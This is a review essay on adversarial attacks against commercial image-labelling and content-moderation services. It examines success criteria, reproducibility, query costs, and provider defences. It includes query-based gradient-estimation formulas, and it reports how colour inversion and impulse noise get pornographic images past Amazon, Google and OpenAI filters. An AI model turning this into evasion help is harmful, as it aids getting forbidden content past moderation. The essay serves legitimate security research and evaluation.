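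### Rules for untargeted attacks

Researchers who judge relevance themselves can work with any set of labels. Liu and colleagues did this with Clarifai, and Hosseini and colleagues did it with Google, under the stricter requirement that the outputs be "completely different". These judgements may be sensible, but nobody else can repeat them, and a judge who knows which images are adversarial may see the change they expect. Readers also can't check the Clarifai judgements from the printed labels. Liu and colleagues print five labels per image, ranked first by rarity across all of Clarifai's answers and then by confidence, so a common but correct label such as "animal" could be missing even if it had the highest confidence.

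*StyLess* and the test by Cai and colleagues count an attack as successful if the service's top label changes. This criterion doesn't require judging whether the new label is wrong, so it also counts cases where one correct label overtakes another. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes a query-based attack on Google Cloud Vision, notes that the service has a very high number of nearly redundant labels. It argues that untargeted attacks on models with many redundant classes are "not truly adversarial". The criterion can also miss attacks that leave the top label in place but replace every label below it.

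Cummaudo and colleagues found that one of the three services they studied returned several equally confident top labels for 57% to 82% of pictures, depending on the dataset. For one picture, seven labels, ranging from "hot chocolate" to "food", all had a confidence of 98.49%. If a researcher takes whichever label comes first, a change in the order of tied labels can look like a successful attack.

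Goodman and Wei counted an error whenever the top label was not "cat". This test is easy to repeat, but it treats "kitten" and "animal" as errors. It also depends on the service using the expected word. In an example from *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Amazon's service (AWS) labels an unaltered picture of the digit zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol". All three are correct, but a test for "zero" would record an error before any attack.

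Two query-based attacks on Google use a stricter rule that needs no list of synonyms. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) both try to remove the three highest-scored labels of the original image. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores that the service gives those labels for the altered image x′, the attacks minimise

max( s₁(x′), s₂(x′), s₃(x′) ).

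Lowering the maximum means that all three have to fall. In the 2020 paper's panda example, the original top three labels all relate to pandas, and no panda label remains after the attack. Success is less clear when the fourth label was also correct and stays, or when the service replaces a removed label with a synonym. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) reports that Google returns only labels with a confidence above 50%, so a drop from 51% to 49% is enough to remove a label.

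### Rules for targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, most researchers check whether the target appears anywhere in the list of labels the service returns. Qin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and *Everywhere Attack* all do this and treat labels with similar meanings as the same. The weight-pruning paper counts an attack as successful if at least one returned label is close in meaning to the target.

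A long list gives an attack more chances to match by accident. As a rough illustration, suppose that each returned label has an independent probability q of being acceptable by chance. For a list of m labels, the probability of at least one accidental match is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If each returned label has a 1% chance of matching the target by accident, and the labels are independent, the chance of at least one accidental match is 1% for a single label and 9.6% for ten. Real labels are not independent, since "dog" and "companion dog" tend to appear together, so researchers have to measure the accidental rate. Liu and colleagues did so on their local models, where Gaussian noise never produced the target label. But those models returned one label from a fixed list, so the result doesn't apply to a service that returns ten labels and a judge who accepts near misses.

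Synonym lists make the problem worse if researchers extend them after seeing the services' answers. Even a list fixed in advance can be too generous. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reuses an earlier test with five target classes. For one of them, bulldog, the earlier test accepted "dog". Reusing the test makes results easier to compare between papers but keeps its weaknesses.

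A basic check is whether the service already returns the target label for the unaltered photograph. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives an example in which the attack makes Google label a photograph of skiers "dog", a label Google did not return for the unaltered picture. Checking every photograph this way would show how often the target label appears without an attack, and that rate may not be zero. When Cummaudo and colleagues sent a single white pixel to one of the services, it returned labels including "microwave oven", "text" and "sky", with confidences from 51% to 95%. "Microwave" is an ImageNet category, so a targeted attack aiming for it could have been counted as a success on a blank image.

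### Class maps and thresholds

The success rule in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* combines a hand-made map of equivalent labels with a confidence threshold. It can accept a broader label, such as "sports" for a baseball photograph, and changes in the order of the labels don't affect it. But the result depends on every entry in the map and on the threshold.

The threshold is hard to justify because nobody outside the company knows what a score means. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* says Google's scores "seem to be neither probabilities nor logits". A label scored at 50% may therefore not be correct half the time, and the same score may mean something different at another provider.

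Each service also needs its own label map. Cummaudo and colleagues compared the top labels that Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave the same pictures. All three gave the same top label for only 2.7% to 4.7% of pictures, depending on the dataset. The comparison required identical words, so "car" and "automobile" counted as different, as they would in a program without a synonym list. A test that checks for one expected word could therefore suit one provider and make another look unreliable.

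### One baseball photograph under nine rules

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* reports AWS's answer to an unaltered photograph of a baseball: "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. The table below uses two altered versions of this answer, both invented for illustration. In answer A, "Sphere" overtakes "Sports", and "Baseball" is still listed. In answer B, "Sports" stays first, but the other labels describe tennis. The attacker's target in both cases is "tennis ball". "Yes" means that the rule would count the answer as a successful attack.

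| Rule | AWS's answer: Sports 91.7%, Sphere 86.7%, Baseball 78.9% | Constructed answer A: Sphere 90%, Sports 84%, Baseball 76% | Constructed answer B: Sports 93%, Tennis 88%, Racket 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge finds the labels irrelevant to the picture | no | no | depends on the judge |
| The top label has changed | no | yes | no |
| The top label is not "Baseball" | yes | yes | yes |
| All three original labels are gone | no | no | no |
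| "Tennis ball" is in the list | no | no | no |
| "Tennis ball" or "Tennis" is in the list | no | no | yes |
| "Tennis ball", "Tennis" or "Sphere" is in the list | yes | yes | yes |
| Class map with "Baseball" only, threshold 50% | no | no | yes |
| Class map with "Baseball" and "Sports", threshold 50% | no | no | no |

Answer A counts as a success under top-1 change but not under a class map that contains "Baseball". The class map's result is more reasonable, because all three labels are still correct and a customer searching for baseball pictures would still find this one. Under two rules, even AWS's unaltered answer counts as a success. One counts a success whenever "Baseball" isn't the first label, which it never was, and the other treats "Sphere" as a match for a tennis ball.

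Answer B is more harmful because the service has confused one sport with another. A top-1 test would miss this error, and so would a class map that includes "Sports". The map in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* includes "sports" for baseball, so its rule would not have counted answer B as a misclassification.

A small change in the threshold can also reverse a result. If the map contains only "Baseball", answer A counts as a failed attack at a threshold of 50% but a successful one at 77%, because the score for "Baseball" fell from 78.9% to 76%.

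The best rule depends on the purpose of the test. For an untargeted test of labelling, I would give most weight to whether every acceptable label disappears, provided that raters also check new labels the map doesn't contain. A top-1 change is useful for comparing two attacks on the same images but is weak evidence that the service made a mistake. For a targeted test, counting how often the target appears in the list is reasonable if researchers subtract how often it appears without the attack.

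### Why published rates run from under 10% to over 90%

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* reported average misclassification rates of 6.4% at Alibaba and 7.1% at AWS. Goodman claimed success rates over 90% for four services, including one of Amazon's. The difference could come from the success criterion, the distortion, the attack, the surrogate, the photographs or the date. The table gives the clearest available comparison for each of these factors, and some of the comparisons come from tests on multimodal models.

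| What differs | Comparison | Rates | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Liu and colleagues, ensemble images at Clarifai: irrelevant labels, or labels close to the target | 76% and 18% | nothing, since both rates come from the same answers |
| Distortion | M-Attack on GPT-4o with a budget of 4 or 16 | 26% and 95% | nothing reported |
| Attack method | Weight-pruning paper at Google: basic attack, or the same attack with pruning | 27% and 50% | possibly the size of the perturbation |
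| Surrogate | *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, FGSM at Google with VGG-19 or VGG-16 | about 37% and 45% (predicted) | nothing, but chance may contribute |
| Average or best attack | *Transfer Attacks Revisited* at AWS: average over all ResNet combinations, or FGSM with VGG-16 | 7.1% and about 29% (predicted) | the type of surrogate |
| Photographs | IAU-FOA on six multimodal models with 1,000 or 100 image pairs | 75.0% and 85.5% | nothing reported |
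| Date | no comparison with the same adversarial images | none | not applicable |

The predicted rates add up the regression coefficients for the service, the attack and the surrogate, so they are estimates.

The success rates in the table vary most with the criterion and the amount of distortion. Distortion alone can raise the rate to 100%, as in Hosseini and colleagues' test, where noise at 35% density always changed Google's labels. But distortion alone doesn't explain the order of the published rates. Cai and colleagues reached 91% at Google with a distortion budget of only 12, helped by 20 surrogate models, repeated attempts and a lenient criterion.

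The surrogate's contribution is hard to isolate because researchers often change the attack at the same time. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* reports that its average success rate against Google rose to as much as 70% when it used several surrogates. *Everywhere Attack* found Google much harder to attack than its local models. Both papers count an attack as successful if the target appears anywhere in the list, so the criterion can't explain the different results, but their attacks, surrogates and target classes all differ.

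Results from two papers may not be comparable even when the service and criterion are the same. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* removed Google's top three labels in 70% of cases within 5,000 queries. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* did so for 84% of 50 images, averaging 314 queries per success. The 95% interval for 84% of 50 runs from 71% to 92%, so chance could account for much of the gap. The photographs and dates also differed.

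Choosing a good attack and surrogate instead of an average one would explain only part of the gap between 7.1% and over 90% at Amazon, since it would raise the lower figure to roughly 29%. Goodman's looser criterion, cat photographs and surrogate trained on the service's own labels probably all contributed to the remaining difference of more than 60 percentage points, but no paper varied them one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

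### When the service changes

The date is the one factor that researchers can't reproduce. Cummaudo and colleagues sent their two larger sets of pictures to Amazon, Google and Microsoft about every eight days, during two periods between April 2018 and March 2019. Top labels were mostly stable and changed at only one of the services. Where the top label stayed the same, its score changed by about 0.00001 at most. Such small differences suggest that the changed labels came from updates rather than random variation between requests.

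The providers did not tell customers about these changes, and the web address for requests stayed the same. Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study. A case-sensitive comparison would treat "Dog" and "dog" as different labels and could record a top-1 change for every affected picture.

Cummaudo and colleagues recommended that providers identify the model in each answer and let customers request the model from a specific date. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) surveyed 104 developers for a follow-up, *Requirements of API Documentation*, and again concluded that providers don't adequately communicate how these services change. Rekognition's answers now include a model version number, so researchers can at least record which version they tested.

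An old success rate is therefore a measurement of a model that may no longer exist. Suppose that researchers send Google the 500 images from Qin and colleagues' 2022 test again and the success rate falls from 68.4% to 30%. The provider may have added a defence, but it may also have replaced the network, changed the label list or resized uploads differently. To narrow this down, researchers would need to send four sets on the same day:

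- The original photographs would show whether the service now uses different labels, in which case the old synonym list no longer fits.
- The stored adversarial images from the first test would show how well the old attack still works.
- New images, computed with the old method on current surrogates, would show whether the method still works when only the old images have stopped working.
- Noisy versions of the photographs would show whether the service has become more stable in general.

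If the old images fail and the new ones succeed, the service has changed without becoming much harder to attack. If both fail and noise also has less effect than before, better preprocessing or a generally more robust model is a more likely explanation. Comparing the effect of noise requires a noise result from the first test, which most of the papers on new attacks don't report.

If a service's responses are saved, other researchers can score them again under a different rule, even after the provider has retired the model. Cummaudo and colleagues published the raw responses from their study, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* has a public repository with its code, results and class maps. The paper on the Clarifai test prints only a selection of labels for some of the images.

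### What a credible test should report

A test doesn't need a perfect criterion, but it should give readers enough information to see how much the criterion matters. At a minimum, researchers should report:

- Results for the unaltered photographs, marked by the same rule as the adversarial images. For a targeted attack, these should include how often the target already appears.
- Results for noise of equal size on the same photographs, matched in both L∞ distance and RMSD, so that readers can see what the surrogate added.
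- A criterion fixed before the first adversarial image is sent. *Guessing Smart* points out that any criterion can serve if it is a yes-or-no function of the model's output. Researchers can therefore publish the rule as a short program, together with the synonym list, the threshold and instructions for ties and unfamiliar labels.
- Judgements from at least two independent raters who don't know which answers belong to adversarial images. Raw agreement isn't enough, because raters who mark most answers as changed will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing (observed agreement − chance agreement) by (1 − chance agreement). If each rater marks 80% of answers as changed, chance agreement is 68%, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. If a language model does the judging, the report should give its version, prompt and threshold.
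- The raw responses, with every label and score, any model version number and the exact image files sent.
- The date of each request, with the original, noisy and adversarial versions sent close together.
- Confidence intervals, and for comparisons between attacks, the number of photographs on which only one of them succeeded. The weight-pruning paper reports 50 successes out of 100 for its method and 43 for the best alternative. If the new method alone succeeded on 7 photographs and the alternative alone on none, two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. If the numbers were 17 and 10, the probability would be about 25%. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from 50 and 43 alone whether the new method is better.

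## What the tests show about the threat to deployed services

Fuller reporting would make success rates easier to compare, but a success rate alone doesn't show that a deployed service faces a threat. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- An attacker can fool a model whose parameters, training data and labels are hidden.
- An attacker can do this reliably and cheaply.
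- Someone gains by doing it.

The few clear examples from the 2016 Clarifai test are enough to show that an attacker can fool a hidden model. Liu and colleagues got the service to label a photograph of rose hips "Buddha" and "temple", which random damage to the image is unlikely to have produced. Targeted tests on Google's service and on multimodal models have since repeated the result with hundreds of images.

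The evidence that these attacks work reliably is weaker. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the average transfer attack made the four services misclassify 6.4% to 23.2% of images, and random noise within the same perturbation limit caused more misclassifications. Later methods succeeded much more often, but an attacker who sends a finished image still can't tell beforehand whether it will work.

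How serious the threat is depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If each picture succeeds independently, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is 93% at Google's average rate of 23.2% and 52% at the 7.1% measured for AWS. (Both rates are for object labels, so they only illustrate the point for moderation.) Such success rates could be enough for a spammer who needs any one of many pictures to stay online, but not for someone who has to get one particular picture past a filter and loses the account if it fails.

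Most of the tests provide no evidence that anyone gains from fooling the service. If a service labels an owl "vertebrate", or even "cup", the owner of a photo archive has slightly more trouble finding the picture, but it is hard to name an attacker who would benefit.

### Learning from the service's answers

An attacker who can query the service doesn't have to hope that a surrogate resembles it. For the attack on Google Cloud Vision, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* starts from a photograph of a dog, which Google already labels "dog", and gradually turns it into a photograph of skiers. The attack alternates between two operations:

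1. Move the picture closer to the skiing photograph, as far as possible without losing "dog" from the list of labels.
2. Change the pixel values in the direction that raises the score for "dog".

To find that direction, the attack sends copies of the picture with a little random noise and gives more weight to the noise patterns that raised the score. With n noise patterns δᵢ, a small noise level σ and the score F, the estimated gradient is

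(1/σn) · Σᵢ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ).

Google labelled the final picture of the skiers "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. "Snow", "winter" and "ice" followed, all correct, but no label referred to skiing. The L∞ limit was 0.1, twice the limit in the paper's local experiments. Pixels were presumably scaled from 0 to 1, so the limit would be 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

The paper contrasts this approach with the 18% success rate that Liu and colleagues achieved against Clarifai, and gives its own success rates as 94% with partial information and over 99% with full scores. The comparison is uneven because the higher rates come from a public ImageNet network with a known list of labels, while Liu and colleagues attacked a commercial service. For Google's service, the paper shows the skiing picture but gives no success rate or query count. The picture is good evidence that an attacker can fool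 the service, but it doesn't establish how reliably.

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, by Bhagoji, He and colleagues, provides more direct evidence on reliability. They attacked two Clarifai models, one that detects "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures and one for general content moderation. Both models scored each picture on a handful of categories, such as "drug" and "safe", with the scores summing to 1, so the attacks avoided the label mismatch that complicates most other tests.

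Their attack also estimates a gradient. The direct method raises and lowers each pixel value separately and records how the scores respond, which would take 536,406 queries for a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels. Bhagoji and colleagues instead divide the pixel values at random into groups and change a whole group at once. If v marks the k values in a group, every value in it gets the estimate

( g(x + δv) − g(x − δv) ) / (2δk),

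where δ is a small step and g is the difference between the logarithms of the scores for the runner-up and the original category. The attack then moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that favours the runner-up.

On the NSFW model, the attack succeeded on 20 of 21 pictures (95.2%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 99%), using about 200 queries and one minute per picture. In one example, Clarifai's content moderation model labelled a picture of a white drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After the attack used 197 queries to alter the picture within an L∞ budget of 16, the model labelled it "safe" with a confidence of 0.67. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), gives the same example with a budget of 32 and a confidence in "safe" of 0.96.

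The low query count raises doubt about what caused the errors, though the cause makes no difference to someone trying to get a picture past the filter. Two hundred queries are enough for only 100 groups in a single step, so in a 299 × 299 picture each group would contain about 2,700 randomly chosen values that all move the same way. Under simple assumptions, such a perturbation has a cosine similarity of about 0.015 with the true gradient, compared with 0.8 for an attack that knows the gradient's signs. Most of the change is therefore close to random noise. In local tests, Bhagoji and colleagues found random perturbations less effective than their attack, but they report no such comparison for the Clarifai test.

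Two other tests suggest that Clarifai's recognition models were harder to attack. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a method that uses only the service's final decision. The method fooled Clarifai's brand and celebrity models, but they were generally harder to attack than ImageNet networks, and only some of the pictures could be attacked with perturbations as small as those in the local tests. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) reports that a targeted attack on the celebrity model, which can recognise more than 10,000 people, took about 20,000 queries. The attack ran on only five pairs of pictures.

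### What the queries cost

Li and colleagues report that 1,000 queries in 2019 cost $0.17 at Baidu, $0.27 at Alibaba, $1 at both Amazon and Microsoft, and $1.50 at Google. A year earlier, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 after the first 2,500, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. The table applies the lowest and highest of the 2019 fees to the query counts of several attacks to show what they would have cost at those prices, not what the researchers paid.

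| Attack | Queries per image | At $0.17 per 1,000 | At $1.50 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, with one query to check the finished image | 1 | $0.0002 | $0.0015 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, moderation at Clarifai | about 200 | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| Targeted attack on Clarifai's celebrity model | about 20,000 | $3.40 | $30 |
| Targeted attack on a local ImageNet network, all scores visible | 11,550 (median) | $1.96 | $17 |
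| The same, only the top label and its score visible | 49,624 (median) | $8.44 | $74 |
| The same, only the top label visible | 2.7 million (median) | $459 | $4,050 |

Goodman and colleagues at Baidu's security laboratory considered the cost of a query-based attack very high, citing an average of 104,342 queries per image. Those queries would have cost about $157 at Google's 2019 fee. That is a lot for one spam picture but little for a fraud that earns thousands, so whether an attack is affordable depends on more than the number of queries. Providers' free quotas lower the cost further, and Li and colleagues completed all their experiments within them.

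A transfer attack requires resources beyond the fees the provider charges. In the attack by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning the surrogate model took about 160 hours on a graphics processor, although the attacker can then reuse the model for any number of pictures.

Experimenting has also become cheaper. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) report in *Old Tricks, New Models* that in July 2026 OpenAI's moderation service was free within its usage limits, while Amazon's and Google's remained paid. They sent about 600,000 moderation queries in all and ran their larger experiments on OpenAI's service because it was free.

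### What the provider and the website can notice

A transfer attack requires no contact with the service before the upload, whereas a query-based attack sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which can attract attention. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, rate limits and slow responses also hinder query-based attacks.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes that the provider keep a history of queries and look for sequences that seem intended to build an adversarial image. It also introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade this defence, so keeping a history helps the provider but doesn't guarantee that it will detect an attack.

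Returning less precise scores also hampers the attack. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores of their local models to two decimal places, even the iterative versions of their attack succeeded at most 28.0% of the time. Honest customers would also get less precise scores, however. Neither defence works against an image that the attacker computed on other models.

Transfer attacks have less of an advantage in avoiding detection than it seems, however, because the targeted website often relies on a model run by another company. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an attacker can sign up with that provider as an ordinary client, develop adversarial images there, and use them against any of its other clients. The website then receives a single upload whichever type of attack is used. Only the provider could notice the preparation, and it would have to pick out the attacker from its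 paying customers.

The same account would make transfer attacks more reliable. An attacker could use surrogate models to make several versions of a picture, check each one once, and upload only a version that passes. If one version in five succeeds, this takes five queries on average, which would have cost less than a cent at Google's 2019 fee. The method only loosely fits the definition of a transfer attack, because the attacker uses the answers to select images, though not to refine them. It assumes that the website uses the same model and thresholds and doesn't resize or compress the picture first.

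### Moderation as the setting with a motive

Content moderation is the strongest case for concern, because people who want to publish forbidden pictures gain directly when a filter misses them. Some advertisers, for example, post pornographic pictures, and the transfer attack by Lu and colleagues got about two thirds of such pictures past Google's filter. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a 2016 tool that used Clarifai to block nudity in blog comments as evidence that websites had begun to rely on commercial vision models.

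An attacker may not need a surrogate model to evade these services. Alecci and colleagues applied seven simple changes to 1,000 pictures from a pornographic image collection and sent them to Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They counted a success only when a service flagged the original but not the altered version. For noise and blur, they used the strongest tested setting that kept the picture above a minimum structural similarity to the original.

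| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Colours inverted | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Impulse noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Inverted colours look strange, and a similarity of 0.6 allows visible damage. Neither change needs a graphics processor or any knowledge of neural networks. The rates for Amazon and Google also depend on how Alecci and colleagues converted graded answers into a yes or no. Any moderation label from Amazon counted as a flag, whereas Google's service had to rate at least one category "likely" or higher. An image whose Google rating fell by a single step could therefore count as a successful attack, although a website with a stricter threshold might still have blocked it.

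Attackers do much better when they can adjust the change after each answer from the service. Gradually increasing the noise is about the simplest query-based attack. Alecci and colleagues tried a range of noise strengths on OpenAI's service, with no limit on how far the altered picture could differ from the original. Gaussian noise got every flagged picture past the filter at some strength, and impulse noise got 99.56% of them past. Half of the successful pictures needed more than about 40% of the maximum strength, so some may have been badly degraded.

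Results for one kind of forbidden content don't carry over to another. Inverting the colours got 8.11% of the flagged pictures past OpenAI's filter in the pornographic collection, but 34.66% in a second collection that combined sexual, violent and self-harm images. Averaged over all seven changes, self-harm was the most vulnerable of the three categories, so website operators concerned mainly about self-harm can't rely on a test with pornography.

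### What real evaders do

The main reason for doubt is that people who evade filters seem to use cruder methods than those researchers study. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from "abundant real-world evidence" that actual attackers subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Four of the six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, where they could see attacks that outsiders can't. Their claim covers machine-learning systems in general, so it is only indirect evidence about cloud vision services.

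Goodman and colleagues cite research by Yuan and colleagues as the first systematic study of real-world adversarial images. The techniques they list from it are rotation, blurring, added texture, reduction to a single colour, and partly transparent overlays, none of which requires a gradient. Goodman and colleagues consider tests with ordinary image damage more practical than gradient-based ones, because an attacker can rarely obtain a model's parameters. They overlook surrogate models, but their view shows what a cloud company's own researchers worried about in 2020.

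The results of Alecci and colleagues suggest that few evaders have a reason to compute adversarial perturbations, since inverting the colours gets 44% of flagged pictures past Amazon's filter. If providers made their services robust to such simple changes, evaders would have to give up or use more sophisticated methods, and a perturbation that viewers hardly notice would become more useful. An advertiser may also want a pornographic picture to look attractive, which heavy noise would prevent.

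Observations of real attackers are also likely to miss subtle attacks. A moderator can see that a picture is rotated or covered in specks. But if a complaint leads a website to remove a picture with a faint perturbation, the moderator sees pornography that the filter happened to miss and, without the original file, has little reason to suspect manipulation. When the attack succeeds completely, the service records a harmless picture and nobody investigates. Few companies have people looking for such cases. Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite a survey of 28 companies in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, in which only 6 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

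A lack of published incidents would therefore be weak evidence that nobody uses transfer attacks, but it would not suggest that they are common either. The simple tactics that defenders do observe already explain why forbidden pictures get through.

### When protection is worth its price

Raff and colleagues accept that attackers can fool machine-learning models but argue that most companies don't need robust ones, because an attack is unlikely or a cheaper safeguard exists. Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training them can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Leaving aside the cost of training, their model of the trade-off has four quantities:

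- A, the accuracy of the ordinary model;
- p, the share of inputs that are attacks;
- z, the accuracy lost by making the model robust;
- r, the cost of an error caused by an attack, divided by the cost of an ordinary error.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. Setting the expected costs equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

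z = r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p).

If accuracy is 95%, attacks make up 1% of inputs and all errors count equally, z is 0.95 percentage points, as in the paper's example. If an error caused by an attack counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, z rises to 8.7 points.

The tests on cloud services help with one of these assumptions, how often attacks succeed. If only a fifth succeeded, the break-even loss in the equal-cost example would fall from 0.95 to 0.19 points. The tests can't supply p or r, which depend on who uploads pictures to a particular website and how much a missed picture harms the site's owner. For labelling animal photographs, p is probably close to zero, so no plausible success rate would justify a less accurate model. For a public moderation filter, both p and r may be high.

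Robust training is only one kind of protection. Alecci and colleagues recommend that websites combine several signals, test their filters on pictures with realistic changes, and send uncertain or high-risk pictures to further checks or to a person. These measures would help against both simple changes and transfer attacks because they don't depend on how the attacker altered the picture.

### How providers have responded

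There is little public evidence of how the providers reacted. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies concerned and received "very active and positive acknowledgements", but these don't show that any company changed its model. For the 2022 celebrity test, Clarifai gave the researchers permission to use its service within a set budget, so at least one provider was willing to let outsiders attack it.

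Goodman and colleagues judged in 2020 that neither cloud companies nor traditional security companies paid much attention to these attacks. They advised providers to blur incoming images and train their models on adversarial ones. Apruzzese and colleagues also found that practitioners had not made such defences a priority, which they link to the simple tactics real attackers use. If so, the neglect may partly have been a reasonable choice about where to spend money.

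The 2019 study covered five providers, including Amazon and Google. In 2026, impulse noise still got a substantial share of flagged pictures past those two companies' filters. The two studies used different rules for how much noise to add, so their results can't show whether the filters improved in between.
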